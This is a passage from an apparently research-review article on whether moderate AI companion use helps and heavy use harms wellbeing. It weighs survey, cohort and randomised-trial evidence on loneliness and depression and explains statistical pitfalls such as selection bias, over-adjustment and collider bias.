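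The few studies that separate AI use by purpose find that purpose matters. In Perlis and colleagues' survey, personal use was linked to more depressive symptoms, but work and school use were not. Cao and colleagues found no link between students' overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms. But students who used AI to search for information or translate had fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had more. The differences were again small, and the one for companionship was the smallest.

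Purpose also mattered among users of a single companion platform. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. People who used it more intensively had higher wellbeing, but those who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. The "intensity" scale partly reflects how proud people are of using chatbots, so it doesn't measure dose alone. When the researchers used chat histories to identify companionship, the positive link with intensity disappeared and the negative link with companionship remained.

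Asking people for their main purpose doesn't fully separate the uses. Only 11.8% of these users chose companionship, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". It would be better to record minutes for each purpose and draw a separate curve for companionship, though a single conversation can serve more than one purpose.

### Who is left on the platform

Surveys of an app's current users miss everyone who has left. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, studied 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Zhang and colleagues' surveys included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked with at least three characters. Neither sample could include someone who tried a companion for a week, felt worse and deleted it.

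People quitting AI can bend a curve if light and heavy users quit for different reasons. Imagine 100 light users and 100 heavy users, with half of each group scoring 7 and half scoring 5, and AI having no effect. The unhappy light users delete the app because they aren't strongly attached to it, while the unhappy heavy users keep it because they depend on it. In a survey of the remaining users, light users average 7 and heavy users average 6, although both groups started at 6. The light users who quit now count as non-users, which lowers the non-users' average too.

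There is some evidence that heavy users are less likely to stop. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using it (odds ratio 1.95). But the researchers didn't find that people who used it mainly for companionship were any more likely to continue.

People also drop out of the study itself. Of the 1,182 who answered the first survey, 63% did not answer the second, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment site. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to come back. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but they acknowledge that it can't account for differences they didn't measure. A study can avoid both problems by recruiting people when they first open an account and continuing to survey them whether or not they still use the app.

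### When adjustment falls short

Comparing people who were equally isolated gave the right answer in the invented survey because the researchers knew exactly who was isolated. Suppose their questionnaire misclassifies one person in five. Moderate users now score 0.07 points higher than people who never used AI among those labelled well connected, and 0.23 points higher among those labelled isolated. Averaged over the moderate users, the false benefit is 0.12 points, so adjusting for isolation has removed only a third of the original 0.18, even though the researchers could truthfully write that they "controlled for isolation".

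Researchers often lack data on the variable they need to adjust for. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and where people lived. They note that they could not rule out other influences, such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and that their results fit depression causing AI use just as well as AI use causing depression.

### Adjusting for something that use changes

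Adjustment can also remove a real effect. Suppose 100 well-connected people take up moderate use, and ten of them stop seeing their friends, become isolated and fall from 7 to 5 in wellbeing. Moderate use has lowered the group's average by 0.2 points, to 6.8. A researcher who surveys them afterwards and compares them with non-users who are equally well connected will find no harm, because the 90 well-connected users score 7, like well-connected non-users, and the ten isolated users score 5, like isolated non-users.

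The same comparison gave the correct answer earlier because isolation came first and influenced how much people used AI. In this case, AI use came first and caused the isolation, so adjusting for isolation hides the harm that AI use does by isolating people. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment. If the researchers had measured isolation before anyone took up AI, all 100 people would have counted as well connected and the loss of 0.2 points would have been visible.

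Zhang and colleagues' year-long study shows how hard it can be to tell the two situations apart. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. After the researchers adjusted for in-person time, the link between intensity and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant. They interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. If so, the lost company is part of the harm. But they measured in-person time only at the second survey, so some people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of others. In that case, in-person time is a confounder, and adjusting for it is right.

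Readers can easily mistake the lack of a direct link for the lack of any effect. Liu and colleagues report that companion use "does not directly predict loneliness". But longer sessions went with slightly more loneliness (a correlation of 0.10), and they identified problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control, as one of the links between the two. If long sessions lead to problematic use and that makes people lonelier, then long sessions cause loneliness indirectly.

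Adjusting for a result of use can also make use look worse. Cao and colleagues at first found no link between how often students used AI and how satisfied they were with their lives. The estimate fell slightly when they adjusted for AI competence, AI literacy and anxiety about being without AI. Frequent use may build competence, which was associated with higher satisfaction, so adjusting for competence removes a possible benefit of use from the estimate.

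A sensible rule is to adjust for things that were settled before use began, such as age, earlier depression and earlier isolation, but not for things that use may have changed. In a one-off survey, isolation, sleep and self-control could fall into either group, so researchers can only show the results with and without adjusting for them and explain what each version assumes.

### When bias hides a benefit

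All these biases can also make moderate use look worse than it is. Suppose the mix of moderate users in the earlier example of 1,000 people were reversed, so that 300 were isolated and only 80 were well connected. Suppose also that moderate use raised isolated people's wellbeing from 5 to 5.5 and had no effect on the rest. The moderate users would average 5.82, compared with 6.40 for people who never used AI. Moderate use would therefore appear to lower wellbeing by 0.58 points, even though it helped 300 of the 380 moderate users.

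Something like this could be happening with AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found in experiments that companion apps can ease loneliness. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The low wellbeing of companionship users is therefore consistent with harm, no effect, or a modest benefit to people who would otherwise be even worse off.

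Zhang and colleagues checked whether the link between companionship use and wellbeing differed for people with small social networks, and found no sign that it did. This is some evidence against a large benefit specific to isolated people. It isn't conclusive, because among people with few friends, the loneliest may be the ones who look for an AI companion.

A survey can also miss a benefit when people stop using AI because it helped them. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), another interview study, describes a person who used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse social interactions and then stopped, saying "I just don't need it anymore". A survey the following year would count this person as a non-user who is doing well. If the chatbot helped, the improvement would raise the average wellbeing of non-users.

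## What studies of existing AI users show

No survey or cohort study appears to have tested for a J-shaped link between AI companionship and wellbeing. Researchers who study screen time have run such tests for years. *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, the 2017 study of British teenagers, tested for curves under a preregistered plan. The closest equivalent for AI is the study of creativity at work, in which the inverted U failed Simonsohn's two-lines test.

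The belief that a little AI companionship helps and a lot harms comes mostly from combining two kinds of study. Short experiments find that talking to an AI companion eases loneliness, and surveys find that heavy users are worse off.

### How the curve gets assembled

*Self-Expansion Through AI* cites two studies for the relief that companions bring and three different ones for the harm of heavy use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments behind the first half. People felt less lonely after talking to a companion than after watching YouTube or writing a journal, and the relief was temporary. These experiments and the surveys of heavy users differ in almost every respect:

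| | Evidence that some use helps | Evidence that heavy use harms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much people use AI | Mostly the researchers | The users |
| Comparison | Another activity, such as watching YouTube | Lighter users or non-users |
| Outcome | Loneliness after a chat or over a week | Usual loneliness, depression or life satisfaction |

Suppose each chat makes a person less lonely for an hour, but no amount of chatting changes how lonely anyone usually is. Suppose also that lonely people chat more. An experiment would then find that a 15-minute chat reduces loneliness, and a survey would find that heavy users are lonelier. Together the two results look like a J-shaped link, even though heavy users get the same relief from each chat as light users and moderate use makes nobody less lonely in general.

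Perlis and colleagues mention a report by Phang and colleagues, who analysed more than 3 million AI conversations. They linked brief use to better wellbeing, and prolonged daily use to dependence and less socialising. The report compares lighter users with heavier ones, because people who never use AI leave no conversations to analyse. It is therefore evidence about the right arm of the J but not the left.

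*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, rates the evidence that companions reduce loneliness as "emerging" at best. It says that dependence and the displacement of human contact are documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured how much companions cause these harms in the general population.

### Depression among 20,847 US adults

The survey by Perlis and colleagues is large enough to show a curve, and it asked people to choose between seven levels of use.

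| How often people used AI | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11,338 | 54.4% |
| Once or twice | 2,891 | 13.9% |
| About once a month | 1,227 | 5.9% |
| About once a week | 1,407 | 6.7% |
| Several times a week | 1,832 | 8.8% |
| Every day | 1,053 | 5.1% |
| Several times a day | 1,099 | 5.3% |

The outcome was a depression score from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more usually means a person should be considered for treatment. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it every day scored 1.08 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62) and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37), after adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors.

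The shape of the curve depends on the 7,357 people who use AI, but not every day. The curve is a J only if they have reliably fewer symptoms than people who never use AI. The article plots their results but gives numbers only for the two daily groups, and its text doesn't mention any group of users with fewer symptoms than non-users. The two published differences are equally consistent with a J, a steady rise, and a line that stays flat until people use AI every day.

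The "once or twice" group could serve the same purpose as occasional drinkers in the alcohol studies. Using AI twice can hardly protect anyone from depression. If this group had as few symptoms as weekly users, and fewer than people who never use AI, the most likely reason would be that people who try AI differ from people who don't.

The differences at the top of the scale are small (about 0.16 and 0.13 SD), and symptoms don't clearly keep rising beyond daily use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson calls such effects too trivial to worry about. He may be dismissing them too quickly, because a small average effect can include large effects on some people. If one daily user in ten scored ten points higher because of AI and the other nine were unaffected, the average difference would be one point.

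The link was clear among people aged 25 to 44 and 45 to 64, but not among younger or older adults. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms* (Lee, 2026) suggests that people in midlife may turn to AI under pressure from work, caring for relatives or a strained marriage. The difference may also reflect sample size, since there were only 214 daily users in the youngest group and 155 in the oldest, compared with 1,159 and 624 in the two middle groups.

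The same team examined whether frequent users later become more depressed. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 with a method meant to imitate a randomised trial. At follow-up, people who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower for depression than the others (interval −0.94 to 0.59).

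This result doesn't rule out an effect of daily use as large as the gaps in the bigger survey, because "frequent" users included people who used AI several times a week. In the bigger survey, only 54% of such a group used it daily. If daily use added about one point and less frequent use added nothing, the average effect across the group would be about 0.5 points, which is inside the interval. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people returned for the follow-up. An analysis that divides people into frequent users and everyone else also can't show a J, because it puts non-users and light users in the same group.

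### When surveys ask about companionship

In the larger survey by Perlis and colleagues, 87% of daily users said they used AI for personal purposes, and personal use was associated with a depression score 0.31 points higher. Lee points out that "personal" covers at least three things: solving practical problems, asking for advice and seeking company. Lee predicts that seeking company will have the strongest link with depression.

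A survey of 1,379 Chinese students fits that prediction. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* reports a correlation of 0.17 between depression and companionship use, and almost none (0.02) between depression and using AI for learning. Even the first correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation between students. The researchers treated depression as the cause of companionship use, while the usual worry is that AI use causes depression, and a survey taken once can't show which is right.

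The larger Chinese survey by Cao and colleagues found that purpose mattered and overall frequency didn't. The estimates for frequency were close to zero for both depressive symptoms (−0.016 SD) and life satisfaction (−0.030 SD). This is weak evidence against a J, for three reasons:

- The researchers fitted a straight line. If non-users and heavy users were equally unhappy and moderate users were happier, the best straight line could be perfectly flat.
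- Most students used AI a lot. The average was 4.27 on a scale where 1 meant never and 5 almost every day, so there were probably few non-users to compare them with.
- The frequency question was about study and work. About 19% of students said they used AI for chat or companionship, but the survey didn't ask how often they did so.

Zhang and colleagues have better data on companionship, from 1,131 users of Character.AI. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using it had wellbeing about 0.48 SD lower than other users (interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was about 0.31 SD larger for each additional SD in intensity of use, and it was also larger among those who told their chatbots more about themselves.

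The first of these results describes a gap in wellbeing between companionship users and other users. Among users in general, wellbeing was higher at higher intensity, so the gap could widen because the other users did better, even if intensive companionship users did no worse than light ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that companionship becomes more harmful with heavier use. Everyone in the study used Character.AI, so there were also no non-users to form the left arm of a J.

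Other studies include non-users but don't distinguish levels of companionship use. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* compares companionship users with non-users in a sample of 427, but its main analysis treats companionship use as a yes-or-no question, so that analysis can't show a curve. To find a J, a survey needs both non-users and several levels of companionship use, and these surveys have only one or the other.

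### How a cross-lagged model works

Studies that survey the same people repeatedly can at least show what changed first. Many use a cross-lagged model, which predicts each variable from earlier values of both. In its simplest form, leaving out constants and random error, it has two equations:

loneliness at survey 2 = a × loneliness at survey 1 + b × AI use at survey 1

AI use at survey 2 = c × AI use at survey 1 + d × loneliness at survey 1

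The numbers a and c measure how steady loneliness and AI use are over time, and b and d are the "cross-lags". If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely at the start, those who used AI more were lonelier later. If d is positive, then among people who used AI equally at the start, the lonelier ones used it more later. A study that finds a clearly positive d and a b near zero supports reverse causation.

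This simple version can mislead because a single answer is a poor measure of how lonely someone usually is. A shy woman having a good week may give the same answer as an outgoing woman having a bad one, but the shy woman will probably be lonelier at the next survey. If shy people also use chatbots more, b will be positive even if chatbots don't affect loneliness.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, shows signs of this problem. The first model fitted poorly, and the fit improved when the researchers linked each score directly to the same score two surveys earlier. This suggests that students differed in lasting ways that a single earlier score didn't capture.

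A common solution is the random-intercept cross-lagged model. As *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* explains, it separates stable differences between people from changes within each person. In effect, it estimates everyone's usual level and then asks what happens after they depart from it. Here is an invented example with two people:

| | Minutes of chatbot use a day | Loneliness at the next survey |
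|---|---|---|
| Mia, spring | 10 | 32 |
| Mia, summer | 20 | 28 |
| Omar, spring | 60 | 62 |
| Omar, summer | 70 | 58 |

Omar uses the chatbot more than Mia and is much lonelier, so comparing the two people suggests harm. But both were less lonely after they increased their use, so comparing each person before and after suggests a benefit. Advice to an individual depends on the before-and-after comparison, because such advice concerns what would happen if that person changed their habits.

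The choice of model can change a study's conclusion. *Beyond access*, a study of technology use and depression among older Chinese adults, found a strong link between people's usual levels of the two (a correlation of 0.56). But changes in a person's use barely predicted that person's later depression (an estimate of −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10).

Comparing people with themselves over time removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as a shy temperament, but not of things that change. For example, a break-up can make someone lonelier and also lead them to download a companion app. These comparisons also provide little evidence about starting to use AI from people who never use it, since their use never changes.

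These models usually estimate one slope for the whole range of use, which is a particular problem when the link is J-shaped. In the invented table at the beginning, loneliness was 40 with no use, 30 with moderate use and 60 with heavy use. Suppose AI use caused those differences, and that during a study equal numbers of people moved from no use to moderate use and from moderate to heavy use. The first group would become 10 points less lonely and the second 30 points lonelier. On average, loneliness would rise by 10 points per step, so even starting to use AI would appear to make people lonelier.

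### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times in a year. They measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed.

On one measure, a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. The other, a broader measure of social connection, changed less over time. People who felt less connected on this measure later used chatbots more, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

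Both results could be right. A person may come to feel more alone without losing any friends, and a single question about feelings might detect that sooner than a broad scale. But a single question is also noisier, and testing two directions on two measures makes a chance finding more likely. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the study found an effect of increasing chatbot use "even in small amounts". A small increase can happen at any level of use, such as from two hours a day to two hours and ten minutes. The finding would be evidence against the left arm of a J if it held for people who hardly use chatbots. But if the estimate is a single slope, as in most such models, the model assumes that a small increase has the same effect at every level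 of use.

### The Character.AI follow-up

In Zhang and colleagues' year-long study of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 answered the second survey. The odds of answering it were about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in initial wellbeing and about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use.

Simple comparisons between the two surveys are misleading because the people who came back for the second had been less happy to begin with. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone who started and 4.41 among those who came back, so the difference overstates any decline. The main analysis instead uses each person's wellbeing at the start and corrects for who dropped out.

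The main result is that the intensity of people's Character.AI use at the start had no clear direct link to their wellbeing a year later (−0.03 SD, interval −0.13 to 0.06). But it predicted later intensity (0.42), which was associated with lower wellbeing (−0.08). Multiplying the last two numbers gives an indirect link of −0.03. The researchers conclude that sustained use is associated with lower wellbeing over time.

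The follow-up survey measured intensity and wellbeing at the same time, so the second link in that chain can't show which changed first. Some people may have become unhappy during the year and used chatbots more as a result, which would produce the same −0.08. The proposed route through less time with other people has the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues tried to check this by simulating how much people used chatbots between the two surveys, mixing each person's first and follow-up answers in different proportions. Higher use was linked to lower wellbeing in every mix, but the link weakened as the first answer received more weight, so it depended largely on the follow-up answers. This method can't show whether the chatbot use or the unhappiness came first, because most of the mixes include the follow-up answer, which unhappiness might have influenced.

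The researchers recorded the 108 people who had stopped as having zero use at follow-up, which matters for the J-shaped link. In one place the paper describes them as having left Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. If some had moved to a different companion app, their true use wasn't zero.

Leaving these quitters out made the link between intensity and wellbeing steeper, at −0.12 instead of −0.08. So the quitters were probably doing somewhat worse than the trend among continuing users would predict for people with no use. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a sick-quitter effect would look the same, and the difference could create a false left arm in a curve drawn from these data. The study included no one who had never used Character.AI, so the quitters can't be compared with people who never started.

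The follow-up also suggests that moderate use may not be a stable category. Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were also more likely to use them for companionship later, even after accounting for their earlier companionship use. Someone who chats for fun for 20 minutes a day in one survey may be a companionship user by the next, so a single measurement can misplace people on the curve for much of the year.

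### Light use in the data researchers already have

Researchers could learn more about moderate use without running new surveys. Perlis and colleagues could publish the numbers for their four lighter groups and repeat the analysis with only non-users and people who use AI for personal purposes. The repeated analysis wouldn't isolate companionship, but it would exclude people who use AI only for work or school.

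The Character.AI surveys asked people how long they chatted each day, in six bands from under 10 minutes to over 3 hours. Zhang and colleagues averaged the answers with those to six other questions, such as how sorry people would be to lose their chatbots. Average wellbeing in each time band, for companionship users only, would show whether the lightest users do better than the heaviest. It would also separate time spent chatting from attachment, which the combined scale can't do.

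The four surveys by Folk and Dunn may be the most useful for interpreting the left arm of the J. Some of their participants probably began using chatbots for company during the year. If enough did, the researchers could compare them with people who had been equally lonely but didn't start, and analyse increases among existing users separately. The beginners would still have chosen when to start, perhaps just after a loss or a move to a new city, and their loneliness might have eased in the following months even without a chatbot.

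## What randomised trials of AI use have found

In a randomised trial, people don't choose when to start using a chatbot. But random assignment makes only the comparison between the assigned groups fair. If researchers randomly assign each person a chatbot with a certain voice and let people choose how long to talk, the trial can test the effect of the voice, but any link it finds between minutes of use and wellbeing is only a correlation, as it would be in a survey.

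How to interpret a J-shaped curve depends on whether researchers assigned the amount of use or people chose it. A direct test of the curve would assign people to no, moderate or heavy companionship use, and no trial appears to have done this. Several trials have assigned people to either a few minutes a day or none, which tests only the low-use end of the curve, at a single level.

### Relief after 15 minutes

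*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* makes the best case for a benefit. In one of its experiments, in April 2023, researchers randomly assigned 601 people recruited online to one of five ways of spending 15 minutes. The table gives average loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
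| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Talking to a companion posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Talking to the AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger. The largest difference was between talking to the companion and doing nothing, partly because doing nothing was unpleasant. Participants in that group sat alone without a phone, a pet or anyone to talk to, and became lonelier.

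The companion's lead over YouTube was only 3.7 points. The 2024 working paper compares each group with its own starting score and reports a significant fall for the companion group and a fall just short of significance for the YouTube group (p = 0.064). These results don't establish that the companion did better than YouTube, because that would require comparing the two falls directly.

These figures exclude more than half of the original participants. Most of those excluded failed a comprehension question that seems to have been confusing, and the results held when the researchers included them. The row for the disguised companion is less reliable. The analysis kept only the 37% of that group who believed they were talking to a person. The group also included people who had waited a minute for a human partner without getting one. Its large fall in loneliness therefore doesn't come from a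 purely random comparison.

In a second, week-long experiment, researchers randomly assigned people either to talk to an AI companion every day or just to answer a short daily survey. They report that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the seven days. They treat the drop in loneliness from before a chat to after it as the crucial result, but that drop could recur every day without changing how lonely people usually are. The two groups' usual loneliness is harder to compare because 23% of the companion group dropped out, compared with 14% of the survey group.

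### Daily conversations over several weeks

Guingrich and Graziano measured more lasting outcomes. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots and did their task on 6.6 days a week on average, so most followed their assignment. Over the 21 days, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships.

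The two groups did differ in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but was no longer significant on day 21. Using Replika may have made people want more human contact, or reminded them of a need it didn't meet.

The trial is too small to rule out a modest effect. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, about 78 in each group. Comparing final scores in groups of that size will usually detect a difference of about 0.45 SD but can easily miss one of 0.2 SD, which would be a worthwhile benefit from ten minutes a day.

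The paper gives most attention to a different result, that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. But the trial did not randomise how humanlike people found Replika, so this result is observational. Scores on the separate social health scale did not differ significantly between people who saw it as more humanlike and those who didn't.

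Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to act as a supportive friend. Another texted a randomly assigned fellow first-year student. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

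UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Together with the 15-minute experiment, this suggests that a companion can make people feel better each day without making them less lonely two weeks later. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, but students offered Sam less in return. Li suspects that caring for someone else is part of what eases loneliness.

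The comparison between Sam and the human peers wasn't quite even. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the paired students met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end, so a peer could become an actual friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

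For the left arm of the J, though, the important comparison is between Sam and the journal, which is close to a comparison between light companionship use and none. The students' meeting in the laboratory doesn't affect this comparison. A chatbot with a better memory might have done better, and with about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

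Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, ran a smaller trial in Singapore. All 52 students talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes on five evenings and wrote in a journal on five others, in random order. Their self-esteem was slightly lower after the ChatGPT week than after the journal week (2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale, p = 0.045). The other nine measures of wellbeing, including loneliness, showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence of harm, because if ten outcomes were independent and the treatment did nothing, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

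### A small gain and a possible loss

One longer trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), did find lasting benefits, but it tested Flourish, an app built to improve students' mental health. Students with the app became calmer over time and felt a stronger sense of belonging at their university, while the comparison group changed little. The gains were small. On the scale the researchers used, the standardised effects on calm and on a measure of wellbeing were both 0.04, and vigour did not change significantly.

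These are intention-to-treat effects, which are differences between the groups as assigned, including students who hardly opened the app. They estimate the effect of a university offering Flourish to its students, and regular users might gain more. An app that coaches people towards better mental health may not work like one that offers friendship or romance, so the result is weak evidence about Replika or Character.AI.

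The largest experiment, by contrast, found that personal conversations with AI chatbots lowered wellbeing. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the experiment, which was reported in a working paper from CESifo, an economics research network. It followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half were assigned to hold these conversations, and the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the other group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

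If participants were randomly assigned, this experiment is the most direct evidence so far against the left arm of the J. Osmonbekov calls it a causal test but doesn't say how people were assigned to groups. The article also gives no effect sizes, which matter because with about 6,000 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect a difference of 0.05 SD, which would make little difference to anyone's life.

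The French result also concerns people who talked to a chatbot because a study asked them to. This may leave people who would rather have phoned a friend worse off and help those with nobody to phone, and an average over 12,365 adults combines both effects. The comparison group's "normal lives" may also have included some chatbot use, so its dose probably wasn't zero.

### More minutes, chosen by the users

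In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format and topic. The format was text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. The topic was open, personal (such as what the person felt most grateful for) or non-personal (such as how historical events shaped technology).

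In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), everyone received a chatbot, so the trial can't compare use with non-use. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of the paper that holidays or the change of season could account for that.

The participants chose how long they talked. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28. People who talked for longer were lonelier at the end than others who had started equally lonely. They also saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and had more trouble controlling their use.

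Because people chose how many minutes they spent using AI, this is the same kind of evidence a cohort study provides. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day can't remove the effect of something that happened later, such as a break-up in the second week.

The low end of the range is also hard to interpret, because people who averaged one minute a day were not doing what they had agreed to do, and may have been busier or less interested than the rest. At the high end, 28 minutes a day is far less than some people spend with an AI companion. If the link is causal, it suggests that harm begins at levels of use many people would call moderate, but it doesn't show what happens at three hours a day.

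The later abstract, from Fang and colleagues, differs from the first version on what random assignment showed:

| | First version, March 2025 | Later abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness and dependence at the same number of minutes, with the advantage fading in heavier users | No significant effect |
| Personal compared with open topics | Slightly more loneliness, less dependence | No significant effect |
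| More minutes a day | Worse on all four outcomes | Worse outcomes, whatever the assigned condition |

AI Frontiers' claim that voice has an advantage over text at low to moderate use matches the first version. The later version is the better source on the effects of the assigned formats.

The first analysis adjusted for how long people talked, but the assigned format had affected that. People assigned to text averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging voice. An invented example shows why the adjustment can mislead. Half of the people in each group are contented and half are lonely, and the chatbot doesn't change how anyone feels.

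| | Minutes a day with text | Minutes a day with voice | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented people | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Lonely people | 6 | 8 | 60 |

Both groups have an average loneliness of 50, so comparing them as assigned correctly shows no effect. But among people who talk for six minutes, all the text users are lonely and all the voice users are contented, so at equal minutes voice appears to cut loneliness by 20 points. This is the same collider bias that can distort genetic curves for alcohol. It is a reason to distrust any trial result that adjusts for how much people used the product, though it may not be why the voice result disappeared.

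In principle, the assigned voices could be used to estimate how time spent with AI affects loneliness, much as gene variants are used to estimate the effects of drinking. The engaging voice raised average use by 1.8 minutes a day for reasons unrelated to how lonely people were, and the later abstract reports no significant effect on loneliness. But 1.8 minutes is a very small increase. A voice may also affect loneliness in ways other than through time spent, which would break the assumption that the genetic method depends on.

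### A peak in liking

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is the only one of these trials to report a curve with a peak in the middle. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how strongly the model sought a relationship, using five levels from cold and formal (−1) to very warm and personal (+1), with about 400 people at each level. They set the level by adding an adjustable pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, which users couldn't easily undo by asking the model to behave differently.

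People liked the moderately warm model best, found it the most engaging and became most attached to it. Attachment included feeling sad when the week's conversations ended, wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and feeling that it understood them. Both liking and attachment were lower at the warmest setting.

This randomised trial found an inverted U, which the abstract calls a dose-response curve. The dose is the strength of the model's behaviour, not the amount of use. Everyone had the same schedule of short conversations, so the curve doesn't show how much use is best.

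People could enjoy moderately salty soup most whether the salt harmed them, helped them or did neither, so their preference wouldn't show that it was the healthiest. A high attachment score may even be a bad sign. The researchers sorted participants by how their feelings changed over the month and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. When they compared warm models that discussed emotional topics with cold models that discussed politics, the estimate was one more for every 11 people.

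The appeal of warmth faded as well. People rated the warm models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Warm models also improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The health results show no comparable benefit. After four weeks, emotional health, which combined wellbeing, depression and anxiety, was the same with warm and cold models (a difference of 0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, based on loneliness and contact with others, differed by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small effects of average warmth.

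The results give no evidence that wellbeing peaks at moderate warmth, but they don't entirely rule it out. The analysis compares the two warm settings, pooled, with the two cold ones. If the moderate setting helped people a little and the warmest one harmed them by the same amount, the pooled difference would be zero. Comparing all five settings directly would be a better test.

The researchers also randomly assigned what people talked about. Those who discussed their emotions and personal lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British policy (−0.06 SD, interval −0.11 to −0.01). Both groups talked to an AI, so the difference could be a small harm from emotional conversations or a small benefit from political ones.

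For comparison, Kirk and colleagues used a second trial, in which 1,506 other people had one session with the AI and then none for a month. People who had talked about their emotions for four weeks had about the same emotional health as the single-session group (0.01 SD, interval −0.04 to 0.07). Those who had talked about politics did slightly better (0.09 SD). The printed interval for that estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit it and may contain a misprint. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

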